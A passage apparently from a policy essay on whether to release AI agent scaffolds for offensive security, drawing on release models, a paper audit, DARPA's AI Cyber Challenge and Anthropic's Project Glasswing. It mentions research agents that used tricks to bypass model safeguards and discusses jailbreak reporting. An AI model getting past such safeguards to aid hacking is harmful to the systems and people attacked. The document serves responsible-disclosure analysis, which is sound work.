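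People also used AI in 2026 to reconstruct source code from finished programs, as Happe and colleagues had warned they could. An AI agent can run its reconstruction next to the original and correct any difference in behaviour, so it can work for a long time without a person checking it. The reconstruction can be useful without matching the original line by line. Scaffolds are especially exposed because much of their value may lie in prompts, which programs often store as plain text.

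Reconstruction requires a copy of the program. If the builder runs the scaffold on a private server, users see only what it sends back and have to infer the rest. They are in much the same position as the people who copied AlphaEvolve from its description.

### Who gains how much from a release

These cases show that withholding delays some people much more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. The paper is about open-weight models, so applying its analysis to scaffolds goes beyond what Commey does.

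In Commey's model, a developer can release an AI model or withhold it. While the developer withholds it, each group of people looks for a substitute good enough for the task in question. They might build one, steal the original, buy access through an intermediary or get a competitor's version. A group still without a substitute has a constant chance of getting one in each short period. Commey calls this rate λ (lambda), and the average wait is 1/λ.

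The rates for different routes can be added together. Suppose a group of attackers has a rate of 0.3 a month for building its own substitute, 0.05 for obtaining a leaked copy and 0.15 for getting a competitor's version. Its total rate is 0.5 a month, so it waits two months on average.

By time t, the group has a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt). An immediate release would raise that probability to 1, so it adds e^(−λt), the chance that the group would still have had nothing. If the capability is worth q to the group, the release adds

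q × e^(−λt)

to its expected capability at time t.

The following figures are invented. They show what releasing a scaffold now would add three months later.

| Group | Rate λ, per month | Average wait | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers | 0.5 | 2 months | 78% | 0.22q |
| Small defenders | 1/6 | 6 months | 39% | 0.61q |
| Unskilled attackers | Near 0 | Very long | Near 0% | About 1q |

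Capable attackers gain least because most of them would have a substitute by then. Withholding the scaffold mostly delays small defenders and unskilled attackers.

The answer also depends on when one measures it. After one month, release adds 0.61q for the capable attackers and 0.85q for the small defenders. After a year, it adds almost nothing for the capable attackers and 0.14q for the small defenders, but still nearly the full q for the unskilled attackers.

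Defenders can also find substitutes faster than attackers. Commey gives a case in which defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 a year and capable attackers at only 0.2. After one year, release adds about 3.7 times as much for the attackers as for the defenders. This could happen with a scaffold if most security companies already had good agents of their own and criminals did not.

The value q can also differ between groups. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, but the capability is worth five times as much to the attackers. After one year, release adds 0.68 units for the attackers and 0.61 for the defenders. A builder therefore has to measure uplift separately for each group before using the formula.

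### From capability to harm

The table doesn't show whether to release the scaffold. A unit of capability may do much good in a hospital and little harm in an amateur's hands, or the reverse. Commey multiplies each group's gain by the benefit or harm each unit would produce, and adds a penalty because nobody can recall a release.

Suppose that one unit of q is worth 10 points of benefit if small defenders have it. It does 8 points of harm if capable attackers have it and 2 if unskilled attackers do. These weights include the number of people in each group. The inability to recall the scaffold costs 1 point. After three months:

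- benefit = 10 × 0.61 = 6.1
- harm = (8 × 0.22) + (2 × 1) + 1 = 4.8

Release is better by 1.3 points. If unskilled attackers would do 4 points of harm instead of 2, the total harm rises to 6.8 and withholding is better, even though the speed of substitution is the same. The decision here depends on how much harm unskilled attackers would do with the scaffold, which is very hard to estimate.

Commey's own simulations are similarly inconclusive. They compare four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open release with safeguards, and open release with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open release with safeguards came out best most often, in 43.6 per cent of cases. But every policy came out best in some cases, and the shares depended heavily on the ranges of values Commey allowed. Controlled access came out best in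 7.7 per cent of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3 per cent with wide ones. Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities that a policy is right.

The model is still useful for finding gaps in an argument. Someone who wants to withhold a scaffold because "attackers would use it" needs to say which attackers, and how long they would otherwise go without it. The argument for releasing it because "attackers have it already" leaves out unskilled attackers, who may not have it.

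### The chance that a defender-first window works

Early access gives selected defenders a head start only if they finish protecting themselves before the public release and before capable attackers obtain a substitute. Arora, Telang and Xu analysed a similar problem for software flaws. Commey notes that an attacker obtaining a substitute corresponds to rediscovery of a flaw, and the selected defenders' preparations correspond to the vendor's patch.

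Let μ (mu) be the rate at which a selected defender finishes its preparations, λ the rate at which capable attackers obtain a substitute, and τ (tau) the length of the window. The chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that the defender finishes before the attackers if the race has no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes. With μ = λ = 0.5 a month and a three-month window, the result is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−3)), or about 0.48.

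Doubling the window to six months raises this only to about 0.50, since a defender who is only as fast as the attacker wins at most half the time. Doubling the defender's speed instead, to μ = 1, raises it to 0.66. If attackers are very fast, no window helps much. In one of Commey's cases, where defenders work at a rate of 0.5 a year and attackers at 4, a one-year window succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and an endless window would hardly increase that.

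A defender finishes with an attack scaffold only after running it on its own network and repairing the weaknesses it finds, which can take much longer than installing it. The formula also describes only a single defender. If the selected group protects a fifth of the organisations at risk, a chance of 0.48 for each of them does not help the other four fifths. The formula also leaves out the chance that a selected defender leaks the scaffold, which would help attackers directly.

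### Where the model may not fit scaffolds

The model assumes that a group's chance of finding a substitute is the same every month. RAND's flaws fit this pattern fairly well, but Chrome's do not. Other people reported 6.9 per cent of Chrome's flaws within a month. At a constant rate, that would grow to about 19 per cent within three months, but the actual figure was 9.5 per cent. Patches ended some of the counts early, and some flaws were probably much easier to find than others. Substitutes for scaffolds may also arrive in bursts, for example when a better model lets a plain agent do what once took a specialised scaffold.

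The model treats each group's search as independent, but if another builder publishes a good scaffold, all of the groups can get it on the same day.

The model assumes that a group either has an adequate substitute or has none, so its results depend heavily on what counts as adequate. OpenEvolve appeared six days after AlphaEvolve was announced, and ShinkaEvolve overtook AlphaEvolve on the circle puzzle after about four months. Treating each of these as an average wait gives a λ of 5 a month for the first and 0.25 for the second. One month after the announcement, releasing AlphaEvolve's code would then have added less than 1 per cent of q at the first rate, or 78 per cent at the second. A single case can't establish a rate, so these figures only illustrate how much the definition matters.

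The basic version of Commey's analysis assumes that everyone can use a model as soon as it is released. Commey also tests delays between release and use, since many people can't run the models they can download. Moonshot AI, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running its open-weight model Kimi K3. Installing a scaffold is much easier, but its user still needs a model. Commey cites a July 2026 AISI estimate that the best open-weight models perform about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. A scaffold that works well only with the newest hosted models may therefore be of little help at first to attackers whose accounts the providers keep closing.

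Commey says nobody has measured several of the model's inputs, including how long capable attackers and ordinary defenders take to find a substitute. The paper recommends naming each group, listing its possible routes to a substitute and estimating what release would add.

A builder can roughly estimate the rate for one of those routes by asking a few competent programmers who have never seen the scaffold to build one that performs as well, using only what the public would know. Suppose three of four programmers succeed after 3, 5 and 8 weeks, and the fourth has not succeeded when the test stops after 12. The estimated rate is the number of successes divided by the total weeks all four spent, or 3/28 a week, which is about 0.47 a month. Leaving out the fourth programmer would make the task look much easier than it is.

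With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.4 a month. At the low end, release would add about three quarters of q after three months, and at the high end, less than 2 per cent of q. Attackers may also have more staff than the test did, or may start earlier or later than the builder expects. The test can still rule out some claims. For example, if none of the four gets close in 12 weeks, the builder has little reason to think an amateur could do it in a weekend.

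### Whether someone else would publish anyway

Builders often defend a release by saying someone else would soon publish the same thing. Richard Socher and the developers of Grover made related arguments about language models in 2019. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that everything would get published if everyone reasoned this way.

Builders can delay a scaffold's publication much longer by withholding together than any one of them can alone. In an invented example, ten builders have comparable scaffolds, and each would publish at a rate of 0.05 a month. If one withholds, the other nine have a combined rate of 0.45, so a public version appears after about two months on average. If eight of those nine also adopt a rule against publishing, the rate falls to 0.05 and the average wait rises to 20 months. But if any of the ten publishes today because the others are sure to publish eventually, there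 is no delay.

The rule works only if other builders follow it. If one company has already announced that it will publish next week, withholding a similar scaffold delays access by a week at most, even if everyone else acts responsibly.

The argument that others will publish anyway has a further weakness, even for a builder acting alone. If someone else is about to publish, both attackers and defenders will soon have a substitute. Suppose other people will publish an equally useful scaffold at a rate of 0.5 a month, on top of all the other routes in the earlier table. After three months, what release adds for unskilled attackers falls from q to 0.22q, and for small defenders from 0.61q to 0.14q. Every group's gain shrinks by the same factor, e^(−1.5), so the decision matters less, but a release that would have done more harm than good still would. A builder who discounts the harm because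 attackers would get the scaffold anyway has to discount the benefit to defenders too.

Copies are also easy to mistake for independent work. OpenEvolve appeared within a week, but its developer was following Google DeepMind's published description. Nobody knows how long an open version would have taken if Google had said nothing. The master's students who rebuilt GPT-2 likewise started from OpenAI's paper. Such cases show that withholding code after publishing the design may delay others only briefly, but not that others would have had the idea at the same time.

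Better evidence would be a comparable project that began before the builder announced anything, or a competitor's firm release date. A builder with evidence like this should take it into account, whatever rule the field might ideally follow. A general feeling that "it's only a matter of time" deserves little weight, because that is true of almost everything and doesn't help estimate how long others will take.

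## Choosing what to publish, what to withhold and when

After measuring a scaffold's uplift and estimating how soon others could match it, a builder has to decide what to release, and can decide differently for each part.

### The options compared

| Option | Whom it helps most | Whom it slows | Cost to reproducibility and scrutiny | Can the builder reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Anyone who can install it, including small defenders and unskilled attackers | Nobody | None | No |
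| Design without code | Competent programmers on either side | Novices, and defenders with no time to build it | Others can test the idea but not the reported results | No, though the code can follow |
| Code without prompts or attack modules | People who can write the missing parts | People who can't | Others can inspect the program but can't repeat the results exactly | No, though the missing parts can follow |
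| Delayed code | Defenders who prepare during the delay | Everyone, until the release date | Checking has to wait | Yes before the date, no afterwards |
| Gated code | Approved users | Everyone else, including defenders with no contacts | Only approved users can check the work | Partly: the builder can close accounts but can't recall copies |
| Nothing | Nobody | Everyone who would have used it | Outsiders have to take the builder's word | Yes |

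If the builder is unsure, withholding too much is easier to correct than publishing too much, though defenders go without the tool in the meantime.

A delay protects people only if somebody uses the time to prepare. During an embargo on a software flaw, the vendor writes a patch. If a builder promises code in six months and nobody prepares for it, attackers just get it six months later. The builder should say what work must be finished before release, such as a model provider adding a safeguard or a group of hospitals testing their networks. A final date also helps, since the PHP developers drifted for two years without one.

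Leaving out prompts or attack modules reduces the risk of misuse only if those parts provide the uplift. In the worked example of a penetration-testing scaffold, the memory mattered far more than the planner. Withholding only the planner would have protected almost nobody and made the results harder to reproduce.

### What researchers do

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduce autonomous agents for penetration testing. They found 35 through the academic database Scopus and 19 more among papers that cite two early works in the field. Happe scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether it discusses misuse, and took doubtful cases to Cito. Two language models also scored the papers, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement.

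Of the 54 papers, 31 (57 per cent) acknowledge that people could misuse the agent, but only 8 (15 per cent) report a concrete step to prevent it. Concrete steps include restricting access for security reasons, reporting a flaw or a safeguard bypass, and giving defenders advice specific to AI agents. Counting general advice as well, such as reducing the number of exposed systems, would raise the share to about a third.

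By contrast, 91 per cent of the papers describe precautions for the experiment itself, such as running the agent on an isolated network. Those precautions don't protect people from attackers who later use the published code.

| What the paper does | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the code | 21 | 39% |
| Releases no code but prints the attack prompts | 6 | 11% |
| Withholds or restricts the code for stated security reasons | 4 | 7% |
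| Does not mention availability | 23 | 43% |

Among papers that released code or prompts, 70 per cent acknowledged possible misuse, compared with 44 per cent of the rest, so failing to consider misuse does not fully explain the decision to publish. But only two of the 54 papers warn that better models will make the agent easier to abuse. Nine used tricks to get past a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentions telling the model's provider.

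The audit measures only what papers report, so some of the 23 silent papers may have withheld code for safety without saying so. If all of them did, and general advice also counts as a step, 70 per cent of the papers took one. Happe and Cito also co-wrote five of the papers they judged. The sample leaves out industry reports, benchmarks and agents built purely for contests, so it is a poor guide to how companies and hobbyists release their tools.

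### Partial releases that protect nobody

Six papers in the audit withheld the code but printed the offensive prompts in full. That is often the wrong way round, because the prompts may be more useful than the code, as they seem to have been for the copies of AlphaEvolve. Builders can also publish prompts by accident, because prompts appear in run logs and screenshots, and remain in a code repository's history after they are deleted from the latest version.

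Another common failure is relying on safeguards that any user can delete, such as a list of forbidden targets. Requiring a person to approve each command is a weak safeguard even if nobody deletes it, because a malicious user can approve the attack, as Happe and colleagues point out.

Such safeguards are still worth including because honest users make mistakes, but they shouldn't count as a reason to consider a release safe. To see how much protection remains, the builder can remove the safeguards, as an attacker would, and measure the uplift again. Happe and colleagues also recommend publishing a threat model that lists what the scaffold refuses to do, what it can't prevent, and what someone could make it do by changing the code.

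### Conference rules and a checklist

Security conferences have begun to ask authors about these matters. Happe and Cito compare the 2026 rules of six conferences, all of which could reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy required a titled ethics section. Only USENIX Security also required an analysis of everyone the work affects, and either mitigations or a list of the remaining harms. None of the six required every paper to discuss misuse, and two gave authors only a sentence or two of guidance.

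USENIX, the association that runs USENIX Security, also expected authors in 2026 to share their code when they submitted a paper. It accepted a few reasons for not sharing, including the risk that people would misuse an attack method "before defenses are deployed", which is also the reason for embargoing vulnerability details.

For the 2027 conference, USENIX made the ethics section optional, though it strongly encourages one and can still reject papers on ethical grounds. It expects familiar kinds of research to need little ethical analysis. Authors can show reviewers their code in confidence and then keep it private because of "adversarial risk", so experts can give a scaffold some scrutiny without it becoming public.

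*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that papers may neglect ethics because their authors are unaware of what the work could do. The audit points to a different problem, since most of the papers name the danger and then do little about it. Happe and Cito expected the 2026 rules to leave this gap open because authors could satisfy most of them by describing harms. Their own checklist asks for more, and it also suits a builder who isn't writing a paper:

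- Discuss ethics in a separate, titled section.
- Name the groups that the agent could help or harm.
- Weigh the benefits against the harms, and explain the decision to go ahead and publish.
- Describe how attackers could misuse the agent, and how better models would change the answer.
- Reduce each harm, or list it as unresolved.
- Consult an ethics board if the work involves people or other people's systems, or if the agent reaches its target over the public internet.
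- Report flaws to vendors, and safeguard bypasses to model providers.
- Tell defenders how to protect themselves against the agent.

### A prompt that stayed private

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues built an agent to attack software with known flaws and tested it on 15 flaws, giving it the public description of each. With GPT-4, the agent exploited 13 of them in at least one of five attempts. Across all attempts, 40 per cent succeeded, at an estimated cost of $8.80 per exploit. With GPT-3.5 or any of eight open-weight models, the agent exploited none. Without the descriptions, the GPT-4 agent exploited only one.

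The researchers told OpenAI about their findings before publication, and OpenAI asked them not to release the prompts publicly. They agreed to share the prompts only on request, but did not say who would qualify. They added that papers on advanced models often leave out details for ethical reasons, citing the GPT-3 paper.

The researchers withheld the prompt, but their paper names the software framework, lists the agent's tools and reports that the code took 91 lines. It also gives the prompt's length as 1,056 tokens, perhaps 800 words, and explains that the prompt encouraged the agent to be creative, keep going and try different approaches. A competent programmer could have written a substitute and adjusted it until it worked, so withholding the original probably slowed novices more than anyone else.

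The decision was still reasonable in 2024. Only one of the ten models worked, and it ran on OpenAI's servers, so an attacker who had to experiment with prompts risked losing their account. No single vendor could have fixed the flaws the agent exploited, because they were in many products and the victims had not installed the patches.

Fang and colleagues withheld their agent's prompts, which made their results harder for other researchers to check. The agent could search the web, so it might have found published exploits for some of the flaws instead of working them out, and outsiders needed the exact prompts to test this. Fang and colleagues had faced the same problem when another team's hacking agent seemed to do much worse than theirs. They couldn't explain why because that team had not released the details, but their best guess was that the prompt was responsible.

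Two months later, the group published a follow-up on teams of agents that attack previously unknown flaws, and it again restricted access. Both papers are among the four in Happe and Cito's audit that withheld or restricted code for security reasons.

By 2026, keeping this kind of prompt secret offered much less protection, because plain Codex could already break into most practice web applications without one.

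### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, made the opposite choice in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The rules required finalists to publish their systems as open source, according to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025). Four of the seven finalists did so on 8 August 2025, when DARPA announced the winners, and the other three did so later.

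DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the agency's reasons for open release. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, argued that existing methods of finding and patching flaws were slow, expensive and dependent on a limited workforce, while adversaries were already using AI. Open release would get the tools to defenders immediately. Hospitals were a particular concern. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* quotes an official who put the average time to patch software in healthcare at 491 days.

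These systems were better suited to open release than Fang and colleagues' agent because they could write a patch for a flaw as well as prove that it existed. The scoring encouraged patching by awarding up to 6 points for a patch and up to 2 for an input that triggered the flaw. Each flaw also belonged to a project whose maintainers could install the fix. In the final, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) also counts 25 previously unknown flaws, 12 of which the systems patched.

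The release probably helped attackers less than those numbers suggest, because publicly available tools could already find about half of the planted flaws and repair about half. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with ordinary fuzzing. When they gave Claude Code an input that triggered each flaw, it repaired 33 correctly. The specialised systems added most where an input had to follow a complicated format or pass several checks, and that ability would also be useful to attackers.

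Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had used their systems to find 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. DARPA and its partner agency had offered $1.4 million for this work and awarded $830,000. Companies that run critical infrastructure were slower to take part. Theori, the third-placed team, had agreements with fewer than five of them. Some firms thought their own staff were sufficient, while others were interested but couldn't get permission.

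*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven systems more than half a year after the contest and found them largely unusable outside the original teams. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down. Some teams had released versions that could run on one computer, but nobody could reuse the best part of one system in another without rebuilding it.

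Chin and colleagues then built a common platform, moved Atlantis onto it and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* describes the platform as the winning team's initiative, so even this work relied on people who knew the system well.

Publishing the code was not enough to get it to the defenders DARPA had in mind, because somebody also had to package it, keep it running and persuade organisations to use it. The same obstacles would have slowed attackers, though a well-funded group could have overcome them. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a former Homeland Security official who warned that attackers might benefit from such tools, but it reports no case of attackers using these systems.

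### A rule for deciding

The rule below combines uplift, time to substitutes, usable defence, severity and reversibility. The builder applies it to each part of the scaffold that could be released separately, and estimates two quantities:

- **Benefit** = honest users' uplift × months they would otherwise wait × share who can act on it + value of openness
- **Harm** = harmful users' uplift × months they would otherwise wait × severity

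The builder publishes the part if the benefit is at least twice the harm.

Uplift is the gain in percentage points over the best free agent, measured on the tasks each group cares about. The waiting time is the time until the group would have a substitute, capped at 12 months because longer forecasts are of little use.

The share who can act is the proportion of defenders able to use what they learn. A hospital that finds a weakness but has nobody to fix it gains nothing. The value of openness is what others gain by checking the work and building on it, and it stays the same when substitutes for the scaffolding appear.

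Severity compares the harm done by malicious users with the benefit to honest users who can act. At a severity of 1, a point of uplift for a month does as much harm as good. The figure has to include the number of people in each group as well as the harm or benefit per person.

The factor of two is there because nobody can take back published code. If the builder can undo a decision, such as by closing accounts on a private server, the benefit only has to exceed the harm. Two is arbitrary, and a more cautious builder might use five, but the builder should choose the number before calculating the benefit and harm.

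A large average benefit shouldn't outweigh a plausible catastrophe, so the rule needs an upper limit on severity. Happe and colleagues suggest such a limit for research systems that could sabotage critical infrastructure on their own, which they say should stay in an isolated environment and never be released openly.

### Three invented cases

All the figures in this table are made up.

| | General coding scaffold | Autonomous penetration tester | Scaffold that automates AI research |
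|---|---|---|---|
| Honest users: uplift × months × share | 8 × 3 × 1 = 24 | 30 × 4 × 0.5 = 60 | 15 × 6 × 0.3 = 27 |
| Value of openness | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Benefit** | **44** | **80** | **47** |
| **Harm:** uplift × months × severity | **2 × 3 × 1 = 6** | **30 × 4 × 1.5 = 180** | **15 × 6 × 1 = 90** |
| Twice the harm | 12 | 360 | 180 |
| Decision | Publish everything | Gate the code | Publish the results, withhold the code |

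The general coding scaffold raises a model's success rate by 8 points on programming tasks and by 2 points on hacking tasks, and the 2-point gain is within the variation between runs. The benefit is well over twice the harm, so the builder publishes everything.

A hacking uplift of 8 points would reverse this, because twice the harm would then be 48. A single new component could cause such a rise. The builder can then leave that component out and publish the rest.

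**The penetration tester** adds 30 points for both testers and attackers. Only half of the honest users can repair what it finds, and the harm, at 180, is more than double the benefit. If every honest user could make repairs, the benefit would rise to 140, which is still less than the harm.

Gated access does better. Suppose the builder runs the scaffold on a private server and approves a quarter of the honest users, all of whom have staff ready to make repairs. The benefit is 30 × 4 × 1 × 0.25 = 30, with no added benefit from openness. If bad approvals and leaks cause a tenth of the harm of an open release, the harm is 18. Because the builder can close accounts, a benefit of 30 is enough to justify gated access.

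If leaks and bad approvals would cause more than a sixth of the harm of an open release, the builder should reject gated access too and withhold the scaffold. The builder should publish if a better free agent cuts the uplift to 2 points or less, because the value of openness then outweighs the small help the scaffold gives attackers. Publishing is also right if someone else is certain to publish an equally good tool within about eight days.

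The AI research scaffold proposes experiments, runs them and writes up the results. Most of the harm comes from honest users, because their work speeds up AI development. The builder guesses that 30 per cent of use would go to making AI safer or to other work of clear public value. That share is too small to justify publishing the code.

Publishing only the results would still inform governments and researchers, but it would help other builders much less. If the results alone are worth 10 for openness and add half a point of uplift, the benefit is about 11 and the harm, counted double, is 6.

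The decision on the code depends mostly on severity. Someone who puts severity at a quarter instead of 1 would publish, and informed people disagree about the danger of faster AI progress by much more than that. When plausible estimates support both publishing and withholding, the builder should choose the option that is easier to reverse, which here is withholding the code for now.

The builder has a better chance of finding out how much the largest AI companies would gain from a release. If they already have research agents as good as this one, a release speeds up only smaller groups. If those groups account for a sixth of the original harm, the harm falls to 15 and the builder can publish. Commercial agents offer some evidence of what these companies have, though the companies may keep their best ones for internal use.

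### Legal limits

Export law can rule out an option that otherwise looks best. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about 40 countries, added controls on software used to create, deliver or control "intrusion software". Intrusion software gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run. The EU applies similar controls under Regulation 2021/821.

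Happe and colleagues recount that researchers, bug-bounty platforms and large vendors objected because the controls hindered routine work, such as sharing flaws across borders. The United States declined to adopt the original wording, and the agreement's members later narrowed it. Since 2017 the agreement has exempted technology that people exchange to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. Its general rules also exempt publicly available software that anyone may share without restriction.

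These exemptions can favour open release over more cautious, limited release. A builder may need no export licence to publish a scaffold openly, but might need one to send the same code to a few approved testers abroad. National rules differ, so a builder planning gated access across borders should get legal advice first.

Criminal law can also affect the decision to publish. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for example, makes it an offence to supply a tool while believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking.

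The EU's AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Happe and colleagues warn that releasing an agent under an open-source licence might count as putting it into service, so the Act could still apply if the agent is classed as high-risk.

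## Arranging private review and early access for defenders

Someone who finds a software flaw can usually report it to the product's vendor. By convention, the vendor is expected to respond, and if it does nothing, the finder publishes on a known date. A builder who wants outsiders to examine a scaffold before release has to find reviewers, get them to agree to respond, and set a deadline, because no single company can fix the problem and no reviewer is obliged to reply.

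The threat of publication also works differently for scaffolds than for software flaws. Publishing a flaw that a vendor has neglected puts pressure on the vendor and warns its users, but publishing a scaffold because a reviewer ignored an email gives attackers the tool without putting pressure on anyone. A review still needs a deadline, and on that date the builder should automatically publish an account of whom they asked, who answered, what the reviewers found and how large the uplift was. The builder should decide separately whether to release the code.

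### Whom to ask

Model providers are the best first contact if the scaffold gets a hosted model to do something its safeguards should block. Anthropic takes reports of suspected cyber jailbreaks (ways around those safeguards) for its Fable 5 model through the reporting service HackerOne, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers other reports from outside researchers. It forbids them to deceive staff or demand payment as a condition of disclosure, and invites them to ask in advance whether their work is acceptable. Both channels are for specific problems, so a builder should send the prompts that get past a safeguard rather than a whole scaffold with a request for comments.

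Government AI institutes have the right skills, but their best-known work is for the largest companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the original and revised safeguards on Fable 5, and Britain's AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on its simulated networks. An individual builder can ask them for a review but should have another reviewer ready.

National cyber agencies and coordinators such as CERT/CC deal mainly with software flaws and cyberattacks. They can help most when the scaffold finds a flaw that affects many vendors, or when defenders need advice on detecting the agent.

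**Software maintainers** need to know about the flaws a scaffold finds in their programs, but they rarely need the scaffold itself. Many have more reports than they can handle. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, received five findings from Mythos: one real vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. A builder should reproduce each flaw, propose a patch where possible and ask how many reports the maintainer can take at once.

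Independent evaluators can be security firms or university groups. Anthropic hired six security research firms to check its models' findings. A builder with little money could pay one firm for a few days of work, or offer a university group the right to publish what it finds.

### What to send and what to ask

The first message should be a page long, with no code or prompts. It should explain what the scaffold does in general terms, how large the measured uplift is and when the builder plans to decide on release. It should also ask whether the recipient accepts this kind of work, who will handle it and who else will see it. Some organisations will refuse, and it's better for the builder to learn that before sending the code.

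Reviewers who accept need the test results, the settings that produced them, a threat model and a list of everyone else with access. They also need to run the scaffold. The builder can let them run it on a private server, or give them the code if they have to change it. Before sharing run logs, the builder needs to check them for passwords and details of unpatched flaws.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have drafted four criteria for judging a jailbreak, and they suit a scaffold well:

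- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could someone else obtain or discover the technique?

The builder should also ask what has to happen before release, who would do it and how long they need. An answer like "Hospitals using this login system need three weeks to change a setting" is easier to act on than "This seems dangerous" because it gives both a reason for the delay and its length.

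Most qualified reviewers have some conflict of interest. A model provider may sell a competing agent, a security company may profit from alarm or from exclusive access, and a government may want to use the tool for its own hacking. The builder has a conflict too, because it wants to publish or at least look responsible. It helps to choose two reviewers with different interests, pay each a fixed fee whatever they conclude, and let them publish their verdict without the builder's approval.

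Paying reviewers doesn't necessarily make them agreeable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers confirmed that severity for only 62 per cent of the flaws Mythos had rated high or critical. Nearly all the reviewers came from the six firms, and the rest from Anthropic. Maintainers were also sceptical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

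### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let selected defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything like it. About 50 organisations took part at first, most of them responsible for widely used software. In a little over a month they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity.

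Mozilla had the clearest success. While testing Mythos, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder or differently the second time, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the models. It could fix the flaws quickly because it owns the code, employs the programmers and sends updates directly to users.

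Fixes came more slowly in the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself, much of which volunteers maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic pointed out that most of the disclosure period still lay ahead and that its count probably missed some patches, but acknowledged that Mythos was adding to the strain on an overloaded system.

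Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count, which on 2 November stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched 12 per cent of what Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic had reported 13 per cent of what its models had found. The backlog of real flaws is smaller than these figures suggest, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check and some are false alarms. The number of reports had also roughly doubled since Garrity's count around the start of September, so maintainers had had little time to deal with the newer ones. Even so, finding flaws was no longer the slow part, and giving more people a tool for finding them would not have sped up the repairs.

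Outsiders have struggled to check the results. Garrity found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, but its summary gave the number as 421. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect asked people to trust it. Anthropic can't safely publish details of unpatched flaws, but for each finding its ledger lists a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the text since it listed the hash, though this can't prove that the flaw is serious.

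Delay also created a risk that attackers would find flaws waiting in Anthropic's queue, since honest researchers could find them. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck notes another case, in which the company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

Anthropic was cautious about releasing its scaffold as well as its model. The scaffold maps a program's code, starts sub-agents to scan it, sorts their findings and writes reports. Anthropic shared it with partners and, from May, also with other customers' security teams on request. Cisco, one of the partners, instead published the specification for a similar system so that other defenders could build their own.

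### Who got early access

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA, the agency that helps protect American banks and power plants, had no access to Mythos, though other government agencies were using it. CISA got access around June, but Defense One (2026) reports that the White House had not given it clear parameters for using the model. Besides access, the agency needed guidance on what to test and what to do with the results.

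On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says Anthropic chose them because of the damage an attack on them could do. For most of the partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

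That is a sensible way to ration access, since one repair by a large software maker protects all its customers. But it favours organisations that already have good security teams. A former CISA employee objected in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* that the programme did nothing for small water utilities, rural electricity cooperatives and regional hospitals. These organisations benefit if their suppliers fix software, but nobody else will find a weak password on a small utility's own pump controls. Most also lack the staff to run such a model, so an invitation wouldn't have been enough. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need access to the best tools, but about 200 organisations had it.

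### The wider release

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasts the release with the company's earlier position that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Fable 5 had new safeguards that blocked hacking requests. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions.

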